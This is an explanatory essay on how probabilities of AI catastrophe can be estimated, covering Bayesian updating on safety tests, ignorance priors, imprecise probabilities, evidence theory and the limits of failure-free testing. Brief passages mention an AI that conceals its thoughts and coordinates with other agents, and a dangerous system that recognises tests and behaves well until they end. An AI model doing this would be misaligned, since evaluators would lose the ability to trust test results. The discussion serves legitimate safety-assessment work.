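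If the batteries share a weakness, a dangerous system that gets past one will probably get past the others. In that case, replacing s with its average value of 0.5 at the start and then multiplying ten times makes the posterior about 90 times too small. This shortcut would be right if each battery had its own unrelated s.

The result also depends on how much probability the assessor gives to values of s near 1. If they thought there was a 10% chance that a dangerous system always passes, no number of passes could bring the probability of danger below 1.1%, because such a system would produce the same test results as a safe one. Software engineers use a related calculation to estimate failure rates from tests without failures.

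### Geoffrey Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, arrived at a P(doom) of 50% by averaging. He explains in Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news report from September 2026, that some years earlier he had settled on 10 to 90% because he didn't feel able to judge where in that range the probability lay. He later decided that the honest thing was to take the average. He still thinks there is enormous uncertainty about which model of the situation is right.

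In October, Irving (2026) presented the estimate to a wider audience in a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He says he isn't claiming precision, and that the number reflects fundamental debates that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

A Bayesian would approve of replacing a range with its average. Suppose Irving expected to learn something next year that was equally likely to move his probability to 10% or 90%. His probability today would have to be 50%, because a coherent person's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. According to Glavred, Irving doesn't actually expect the chance to go below 10% or above 90% before it is settled whether humanity survives.

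But the average depends on how he spreads his uncertainty over the range. If he treats intervals of equal width as equally likely, such as 10 to 20% and 80 to 90%, the average is 50%. If he instead treats intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio as equally likely, such as 10 to 30% and 30 to 90%, the average is about 36%.

Irving also has reasons other than ignorance. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, he thinks a superintelligent AI would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. He considers these very close to abilities that companies deliberately train for. This supports the claim that AI could become able to kill everyone, but it is weaker evidence that AI would do so, because that also depends on its motivations and on what people do.

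In October 2026, Alex Turner, a safety researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, gave a lower estimate of about one in three for the chance that advanced AI causes extinction or catastrophically derails civilisation, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm*. He called this an intuitive assessment, not the output of a formal model. His main concern was that AI developers may not fully understand the priorities their systems acquire in training.

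### Opacity as evidence

Some sceptics decline to give a probability because AI systems are opaque, but Turner sees that opacity as a reason to worry. Grace and colleagues set out the argument that systems nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted consequences, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful.

In Bayesian terms, this means that opacity has a likelihood ratio above 1. Nobody has measured the ratio, but if dangerous technologies were twice as likely as safe ones to be opaque, learning that a technology is opaque would double the odds that it is dangerous. A prior of 10% would rise to about 18%, and a prior of 0.1% to about 0.2%.

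Grace and colleagues note a weakness in the argument that these figures also show. It implies that the risk from an opaque technology is unusually high, but not how high, so the risk to humanity might still be negligible. The assessor also needs to avoid counting opacity twice. A prior for large neural networks already takes opacity into account, because nearly all such networks are opaque.

For the same reason, opacity can't help an assessor decide which of two networks is the dangerous one, but it does affect how much they can learn from testing either of them. Someone who understood a network's mechanisms might be able to work out s, the chance that it would pass a battery of tests if it were dangerous. Without that understanding, the assessor has to average over s, and ten passes leave a 1% probability that the network is dangerous, where they might have left 0.01%.

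### Ignorance depends on how people divide the possibilities

Alexander's 50% and the even spread over s both rely on what Keynes called the principle of indifference, which is that people with no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them as equally probable. Keynes pointed out that this can lead to contradictions. Someone who doesn't know the colour of a book might divide the possibilities into red and not red, and give each a probability of one half. But they could do the same for black and for blue, and the probabilities of red, black and blue would add up to more than 1.

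The survival stories that Cappelen and his colleagues described produce the same difficulty with AI. Someone who gives each of the four ways to survive an even chance of working will put the probability of extinction at about 6%. Someone who assigns equal probability to the stories' five possible endings, four in which humanity survives and one in which it doesn't, will say 20%. Someone who considers only survival and extinction, and treats them as equally probable, will say 50%. All three have applied the principle of indifference correctly. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories, argues that once the relationships between the layers are taken into account, indifference gives a higher probability of doom than it might first suggest.

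The tests also have this problem. Suppose each battery consists of two halves, and a dangerous system passes each half independently with the same unknown probability. An assessor could put a uniform prior on that probability instead of on s. Ten batteries are then 20 halves, so the likelihood is 1/21 instead of 1/11, and the posterior is 0.53% instead of 1%. Two assessors could therefore start from 10%, claim to know nothing about the tests, see the same ten passes, and still disagree by a factor of almost two.

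The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946 that avoids part of this difficulty. For a given experiment, it produces the same answer however the assessor expresses the unknown quantity. When the experiment records whether the system passes or fails whole batteries, the rule puts extra weight on values of s near 0 and 1. After ten passes, the posterior is 1.9%, about twice the figure for an even spread. After 1,000 passes, it is about 0.2%, which is 18 times the figure for an even spread, because the rule gives more probability to dangerous systems that almost always pass.

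One of the two main Bayesian replies comes from Jaynes, who thought that paradoxes like these come from badly specified problems. If a problem would be the same after a change of units, for example, the prior should be the same too, and such symmetries sometimes leave only one possible prior. Nobody has found a symmetry in AI testing that makes whole batteries a more natural unit than half-batteries, or five endings more natural than two.

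Followers of de Finetti prefer to do without ignorance priors. They would ask assessors what they believe about s, given how similar tests have performed. Different assessors will answer differently, but Bayesians can prove that, under certain conditions, people who see enough of the same evidence will come to agree. In the example, they agree in one sense, since both posteriors are well below 1% after 1,000 passes, but the ratio between the posteriors has grown to 18. That ratio matters for a very severe catastrophe, because the expected risks differ by the same factor.

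### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Jaynes discussed a case where leaving out a possibility would have led to an absurd conclusion. In the 1940s the British researcher S. G. Soal tested a Mrs Stewart for telepathy. She made 37,100 guesses, each with one chance in five of being right, and got 9,410 right, almost 2,000 more than expected by chance. If luck and telepathy were the only explanations, these results would make telepathy practically certain. Jaynes still didn't believe in it, because error or deception could also explain the results and seemed more probable to him from the start. In 1978 Betty Markwick found evidence that Soal had manipulated the records of an earlier series with a different subject.

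Jaynes could think of deception. A catastrophe might come about in a way that nobody has thought of, and Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood for that too. To calculate the probability of any hypothesis, an assessor has to divide by the total probability of the evidence E:

P(E) = P(E|H₁)P(H₁) + P(E|H₂)P(H₂) + … + P(E|C)P(C)

H₁, H₂ and so on are the stated hypotheses, and C is the catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all in "Scientific Inference" (1970). Savage had acknowledged the problem in 1962. Savage thought that people have a probability for the evidence given "something else", but that in practice it is likely to be particularly vague.

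The philosopher Wesley Salmon was less optimistic. In "Rationality and Objectivity in Science" (1990), he called the likelihood under the catch-all "utterly intractable", because calculating it would require predicting the future history of science. P. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this is a serious worry, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported as well as the ones they accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that children resemble their parents because particles from all over the parents' bodies pass to the child. According to Stanford, he never considered that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

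In the testing example, the word "dangerous" implicitly includes the catch-all, because it covers dangers that nobody has imagined. Suppose half of the 10% prior is for dangers the assessor understands, with s spread evenly as before, and half is for dangers nobody has thought of. After the system passes ten batteries, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 0.5% if every unimagined danger would have caused a failure, but only to 5.7% if none would have.

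A Bayesian can average here too. If the assessor's average for the unknown likelihood is one half, the answer is 3.2%. But this average has less support than the average over s. The assessor didn't know the value of s but did know what it measured, and could look at similar tests for guidance. They have no description of the unimagined dangers, so they have little reason to choose one half over one tenth. Coherence doesn't require a reason for the choice, so a Bayesian can always produce a number, but a sceptic may not be persuaded by a number with so little support.

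Salmon's solution was to compare only the hypotheses people have stated. The total probability of the evidence is the same for all of them, so it cancels out when one hypothesis's probability is divided by another's. In the example, the odds that the system is safe rather than dangerous in an understood way are 198 to 1, however likely the evidence is under the catch-all. These odds are enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but someone deciding whether to release the system needs the probability of any catastrophe, including the kinds nobody has described.

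Another option is to reserve some probability for the catch-all and transfer part of it to each new hypothesis as people think of it. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, under which adding a new possibility doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. An assessor might base the amount to reserve on how often new possibilities surprised people in the past, although this brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

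The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in "Belief Revision for Growing Awareness" (2021) that the ratios should sometimes change. They imagine someone who sees their partner entering their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. The person concludes that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone else then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party, which the person had never considered. This possibility makes an affair less probable relative to an ordinary friendship, because good friends might well plan a party together.

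Something similar could happen to an assessor who has taken ten passes as strong evidence that a system is safe. If a colleague points out that a dangerous system might recognise the tests and behave well until they are over, the assessor will have good reason to trust the results less, even though they haven't changed. The odds of 198 to 1 were correct only for the dangers the assessor had considered when calculating them.

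## The view that uncertainty needs a range instead of one number

Savage's theorem covers only people whose preferences meet his conditions. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Ellsberg (1961) pointed out that many reasonable people don't want to meet those conditions. His best-known example is a bet on a ball drawn from an urn.

An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win a prize for drawing red than for drawing blue. But many would also rather win for drawing any colour except red than for drawing any colour except blue. Both times they choose the bet whose chances they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for any other colour.

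No single probability for each colour can explain both choices, because betting on red instead of blue requires believing that red is more probable than blue, while betting against red instead of against blue requires believing that it is less probable.

Ellsberg called this behaviour "deliberate and orderly", and people who favour ranges think it is also sensible. They give red a probability of 1/3 and blue a range from 0 to 2/3. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes another explanation, suggested by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, that people suspect a trick because whoever offers the bet may have filled the urn. It also mentions experiments in which fewer people than expected made Ellsberg's choices.

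### Sets of probabilities

The statistician Peter Walley developed a full theory of such ranges in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). An imprecise probability is a set or interval of probabilities used in place of a single number. Philosophers often compare the set to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything and updates it by Bayes' theorem, and the person whose beliefs the set represents believes only what all the members agree on. For Ellsberg's urn, one member thinks that none of the marbles are blue, another thinks that 60 are, and the others cover every number in between. They all agree that blue and yellow together have a probability of 2/3, which the separate ranges for blue and yellow would not show.

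In 2010, the philosopher James Joyce argued that we should represent uncertainty with every assignment of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, and no others, as Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. On this view, the probability of heads is exactly 50% for a coin known to be fair, but the whole range from 0 to 100% for a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Joyce thinks that someone who says 50% for the unknown coin is acting as if they had evidence they don't have.

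Bayesians reply that they can already tell the two coins apart by how much new evidence would change their estimates. Someone who treats every bias as equally probable will raise the probability of heads from 50% to 67% after seeing one head. If they had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, another head would raise it only to 50.5%. The size of the change shows how much evidence lies behind the number, but it doesn't justify many people's willingness to pay more for a bet on the fair coin.

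Ranges also avoid a problem with the principle of indifference, which gives different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are divided, as with the colours of Keynes's book. Walley thought an ignorant person should treat all the colours alike, and that each colour's probability should stay the same however finely anyone divides the others. According to Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, he proved that only the range from 0 to 1 meets both requirements. Someone who applied this to the AI survival stories would not have to choose between 6%, 20% and 50% for extinction, but could say only that the probability was between 0 and 1.

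A narrow range doesn't always mean that someone knows a lot. Joyce imagines an urn of biased coins in which every coin that favours heads has a partner that favours tails equally strongly. A person who draws one at random knows nothing about its bias, but the symmetry makes the probability of heads exactly 50%.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

In his 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn recommends evidence theory, which the American statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory gives two numbers for a claim. Belief is the support for the claim, and Plausibility is one minus the support for its denial.

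Belief and Plausibility can be far apart because a lack of support for a claim isn't support for its denial. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The Belief that he did it is 80%. The other 20% is the chance that the witness is unreliable, but an unreliable witness can still be right. Nothing supports his innocence, so the Plausibility that he did it is 100%.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three faces hidden and three showing, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces could also have stars. Someone who wanted a single number might say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star.

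For AI, Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to one. They are certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Written as [C, N, I], the triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other measures follow from it:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

Experts who say "25%" could mean very different things:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula |
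|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way. An expert with [0.25, 0, 0.75] may say "25%" to describe the strength of the evidence rather than a probability.

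This could also change how people understand the disagreement between the worried group, who put an existential catastrophe at 25%, and the sceptics, who said 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, because triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the worried group and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics would produce these probabilities. The groups would then agree about the case for a catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differ.

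The formula for probability is weak because it leaves out ignorance, which has the same effect as dividing the ignorance between C and N in proportion to their existing values. An expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would therefore have to report a probability of 100%. If the analyst instead divided the ignorance equally, [0.25, 0, 0.75] would give 62.5% instead of 100%, and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would give about 50% instead of 25%. Turning a triplet into a single number requires an assumption about the unknown part, just as a Bayesian needs a prior.

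Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He admits that the answers would still put numbers on something unknowable, and that analysts have had much more practice at estimating probabilities than at rating evidence this way.

### Combining experts who disagree

Lohn gives a worked example with two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If both think the rest of the evidence points against one, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies the parts together:

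- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and divides what is left by 0.71 so that it adds up to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Under computer scientist Ronald Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

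The results change greatly if the experts meant something else by the remaining 85% and 80%:

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
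| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

When neither expert admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. This happens because the rule treats 50% as neutral, so any lower estimate counts as evidence against a catastrophe. But an expert who started at 10% and moved up to 15% has found evidence for one. If both experts had started at 10% and then learned different, independent things, Bayes' theorem would combine their estimates into about 28%.

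Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. AI experts often read the same papers, and an analyst who combined their judgments this way would count those papers twice. For experts judging the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging. With the two experts at 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 5.2%, between their separate Beliefs of 4.5% and 6%.

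The best-known objection to Dempster's rule concerns experts who disagree strongly. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined a patient with two doctors. One is 99% sure of meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. A tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, so Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict between the doctors, makes it 100% certain even though both thought it very unlikely.

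Defenders answer that this follows from what the doctors said. If each doctor has ruled out the other's main diagnosis, only a tumour remains. The mistake, they argue, would be to treat doctors who contradict each other so completely as fully reliable. If the analyst treats each as 90% reliable before combining their opinions, meningitis and concussion each get a Belief of about 47% and the tumour gets about 1%, though the analyst still needs a basis for the 90% figure.

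Dempster's rule can also hide a disagreement. Suppose one AI expert's triplet is [0.9, 0.1, 0] and another's is [0.1, 0.9, 0]. The rule combines them into [0.5, 0.5, 0], the same result it gives for two experts who both say [0.5, 0.5, 0]. A policymaker who saw only the result wouldn't know that the experts had disagreed, and would see no ignorance in it. Yager's rule gives [0.09, 0.09, 0.82], where the high ignorance value makes the problem obvious. But with three or more experts, its answer can depend on the order in which the analyst combines their triplets.

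### How a range learns

A range moves as evidence arrives, because each probability in it is updated separately. Suppose an assessor puts the probability that a system is dangerous between 1% and 50%. The system then passes a test that safe systems always pass and dangerous ones pass one time in ten. The lower end falls to about 0.1% and the upper end to about 9%.

A range from 0 to 100% never narrows in this way. Ten independent passes reduce a 50% starting probability of danger to one in ten billion. But the range also includes starting odds of a trillion to one that the system is dangerous, and after the same ten passes the probability is still 99%. However many tests the system passes, the range will include some starting probability high enough to remain near 100%.

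Philosophers call this belief inertia. Joyce's example is a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Most people would conclude that the coin is nearly fair, but the committee's range for the probability of heads on the next toss is still 0 to 100%. Joyce accepts this because he thinks that people who know nothing about the coin also don't know how the tosses should change their minds. Walley accepted it too, and said that one can't expect a model of complete ignorance to be very useful in practice.

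Joyce mentioned a possible solution, though he didn't endorse it. The committee could exclude members who start out almost certain of heads or tails, and members who rule out any range of biases completely. Vallinder proves that even then, if the committee starts with a range of 10 to 90%, every value in that range will still have a supporter after any number of tosses. This is because some members begin near the middle but are so sure of their opinion that 1,000 tosses barely move them.

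To learn, the committee needs a limit on how stubborn its members can be. Walley provided one in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), which introduced the imprecise Dirichlet model. Each member starts as if they had already seen a few imaginary trials, and the members disagree only about how those trials turned out. The number of imaginary trials, s, is the same for everyone. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, gives the resulting range for the probability of a failure in the next trial, after a failures in n real trials:

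Lowest = a / (n + s)

Highest = (a + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2, the most optimistic prior is equivalent to having already seen two successes, and the most pessimistic to having seen two failures. Before any real trials, the estimated probability of failure ranges from 0 to 100%, the same as for complete ignorance. After 1,000 trials without a failure, it ranges from 0 to 2/1,002, or about 0.2%.

| Trials without a failure | Range with s = 2 | Range with s = 100 |
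|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 10 | 0 to 17% | 0 to 91% |
| 100 | 0 to 2.0% | 0 to 50% |
| 1,000 | 0 to 0.20% | 0 to 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 0 to 0.020% | 0 to 0.99% |

The committee can learn only if we assume that no member's starting opinion counts for more than s trials. A committee representing complete ignorance would include a member whose opinion counted for a million imaginary failures. After 1,000 successes, that member would still give the next trial a 99.9% probability of failing. Bernard notes that if s could grow without limit, the committee would never learn anything.

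The assessor can't determine s from the evidence. One argument for setting it to 2 is that, when a trial can only succeed or fail, the range then includes the answers from two common Bayesian priors. After 1,000 successes and no failures, a uniform prior gives a failure probability of about 0.1%, and Jeffreys's prior gives 0.05%. But an assessor with good reason to expect failures might want a larger s, and an s of 100 would make the upper end of the range about 45 times higher than an s of 2 does. Software engineers use a related method, conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs and then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

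The model also assumes that the real trials are a random sample of the situations that matter, so its range applies only to the kinds of use the testers sampled.

Piatti and colleagues found that testers must also observe the outcomes without error. Suppose an automatic grader decides whether each of 1,000 runs was safe, and it misses one failure in a million. All 1,000 runs pass. A committee member who was almost certain that every run would fail can say that the grader missed all 1,000 failures. The chance of that is 1 in 10^6,000, but some members started out even more certain than that. The upper end of the range therefore stays at 100%, however many runs are tested.

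With a single, moderate prior, such a small error rate would make almost no difference. The committee's most extreme members keep it from learning, so this isn't partial identification, in which even unlimited data of the available kind narrow a quantity only to a range. Excluding those members lets the committee learn again, but the assessor needs a reason to exclude them. Piatti and colleagues doubt that anyone can start real statistical work from so little prior belief, and suggest looking for weak priors that assume somewhat more.

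This weakens the case for ranges as a way of avoiding arbitrary choices. An assessor who starts with a range of 1 to 50%, or sets s to 2, has to defend that choice much as a Bayesian has to defend a prior. Vallinder argues that if people may choose their committees partly by personal judgement, Joyce's view loses much of its advantage over single probabilities. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, however, Bradley (2022) argues that belief inertia isn't a problem for a large class of ranges.

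### Elga's argument for single numbers

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people would always assign a single probability, because nobody has found an acceptable rule for acting on a range. He admits that a range can seem more natural. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste, and the reader has to estimate the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga grants that 10 to 80% seems a better answer than any single number.

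Elga imagines offering two bets, one right after the other, to someone who knows in advance that both are coming and cares only about money.

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Bet A gains $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and bet B does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it is irrational to refuse both. Someone with a single probability of rain never has a reason to refuse both, because bet A is worth taking below 60% and bet B is worth taking above 40%. But for someone whose probability of rain is a range from 10 to 80%, each bet could be good or bad. Many of the rules that Walley and others have proposed allow this person to refuse bet A and then bet B, giving up a certain $5.

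Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. People could bet according to the middle of their range, which is 45% here. But then they would put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, which is as precise as having a single probability. Or someone who refused bet A could narrow their range to 60 to 80%, so that they would then accept bet B. But this would mean changing their mind about the weather without new evidence. A third option keeps the range but requires anyone who has refused bet A to accept bet B. Elga objects that bet B offers the same possible gains and losses whether or not bet A came before it, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

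In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend a rule that Elga had dismissed, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. The worst case is the lowest average gain that any member of the committee expects. Someone who follows this rule can foresee that if they refuse bet A, they will also refuse bet B and gain nothing, but if they accept A, they will accept B to avoid a possible loss, and will gain $5. So they accept both. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) agrees that the rule escapes his argument, but points out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

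A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how that can happen. It involves a claim you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the claim is true paints over the markings on a fair coin, so that you can't tell heads from tails. They write the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and toss the coin. Before you look, the probability of heads is 50%. You look and see the claim, which means the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Since you know nothing about the claim, your range for heads is now 0 to 100%, and it would be the same if you had seen the denial.

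Suppose someone then offers you a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before looking, you expect to gain $10, so you would buy it. After looking, your worst case is losing $40, so you would refuse if you judge by worst cases. If you know this in advance, you should be willing to pay up to $10 to decide before you look. An AI company or regulator that followed the same rule could sometimes have a reason to avoid a safety test whose results were hard to interpret.

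Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's argument for a different reason. They think his assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people who use ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if every rule for acting on ranges were faulty, that wouldn't prove the evidence supports a single number. Likewise, finding two careers hard to compare doesn't mean each has an exact value.

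Carr (2019) suggests that people don't need ranges, because they can hold a single probability while being uncertain which probability their evidence supports. Irving's 50% may be a probability of this kind.

Ranges are also harder to grade than single probabilities. Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules that give people their best expected score only if they report the probability they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, build on a proof that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Organisers therefore can't reward experts for honest ranges as they do for honest single numbers.

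## How much failure-free testing can show

Sceptics, Bayesians and people who prefer ranges all accept that a long run without failures is some evidence of safety. If an assessor knows only a system's test record, the strength of that evidence is mostly a mathematical question. Doctors and engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and the main results come from work on surgery, aircraft software and driverless cars.

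### The rule of three

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that if an event hasn't happened in n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, the death rate could still be as high as 1%, even though a surgeon with that record may start to think that deaths don't happen.

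The formula is easy to derive. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of n tests without a failure would be less than 5%. This 5% is a likelihood, P(D|H), not the probability that the failure rate is above 3/n, which requires a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that a uniform prior hardly changes the limit, which becomes 3/(n + 1).

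An old dye for X-ray examinations caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new dye's reaction rate. That is 12 times the old dye's rate, so the record doesn't show that the new dye is as safe. Showing this would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction. But someone who expected the new dye to resemble the old one, and was 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%, would now put the limit at 0.11%. Most of the difference between 1.8% and 0.11% comes from what that person believed before seeing the 167 patients.

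To show that a failure rate is below one in a billion, testers need about three billion trials without a failure. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Showing by testing that an airliner meets this requirement would take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

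Language models accumulate trials much faster, but a busy system also needs a lower failure rate. A model that answers a billion requests a day, and fails once in a billion, fails about once a day. By the rule of three, a developer who wants to be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in the coming year is below 10% needs about 28 years without a failure at the same volume. Handling requests faster doesn't shorten that period, because the system will also handle more requests in the coming year. Someone also has to check every answer to establish that there were no failures.

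### Predicting the next clean period

Littlewood and Strigini wanted a single probability that a program would keep working. They assumed that failures happen at random, at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). To represent ignorance, they used a prior that gives every value of λ the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem turns this into a posterior of t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over that posterior gives:

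P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t + t₀)

| Further period after 1,000 clean hours | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 91% |
| 1,000 hours | 50% |
| 9,000 hours | 10% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 0.1% |

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, but there is almost no assurance that it will run another million. To establish an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would need to have already observed that many.

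Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. It gives a failure rate between 1,000 and 1,001 per hour the same probability as one between zero and one per hour. They chose it partly because a more usual ignorance prior, which weights each failure rate λ in proportion to 1/λ, produces no usable answer when testers have seen no failures.

They then considered a tester who wants to show that a program has a median time to failure of a million hours, meaning even odds of surviving that long, but who can test it for only a thousand. They asked what the tester would have to believe beforehand for a failure-free test to be enough. One such prior gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and another gives it 49.9%. In both cases, the tester was almost as confident before the test as after it.

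People learn little from a result they already expected. By Bayes' theorem, if a test has probability p of being passed, a pass can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1/p. The tester who started at 45.8% was about 92% sure that the program would pass, so a pass could multiply that 45.8% by at most about 1.09.

An exception is a tester who gave the program only an even chance of surviving the first thousand hours, or about six weeks. That tester could start at 25% and still finish at 50%, but would have to believe that the program, if it survived those six weeks, had an even chance of running for another 114 years. Someone might have grounds for this opinion, for example if they suspected one fault that would cause a failure early and the rest of the design was very well proven.

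Evidence from outside the test could also justify a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the method, n successes out of n give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again, which is 86% after five projects. Combining this with a failure-free test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. The calculation also depends on the new project being like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. An AI developer who wants to rely on the good behaviour of earlier models has the same reference class problem.

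The sceptics' doubts are reasonable for very low failure rates. A Bayesian can always calculate a posterior, but after any feasible amount of testing it still depends mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini still preferred the Bayesian calculation because it shows how much of the final confidence came from the test and how much came from the assessor's prior beliefs. They didn't expect better statistical methods to help, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

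### Shortcuts that don't save enough time

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion without using priors in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight program with a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this target would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would therefore wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

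Testing still takes too long if developers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs take longer to find because those that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

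Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers working separately can make the same mistakes, and some inputs are hard for any team to handle correctly.

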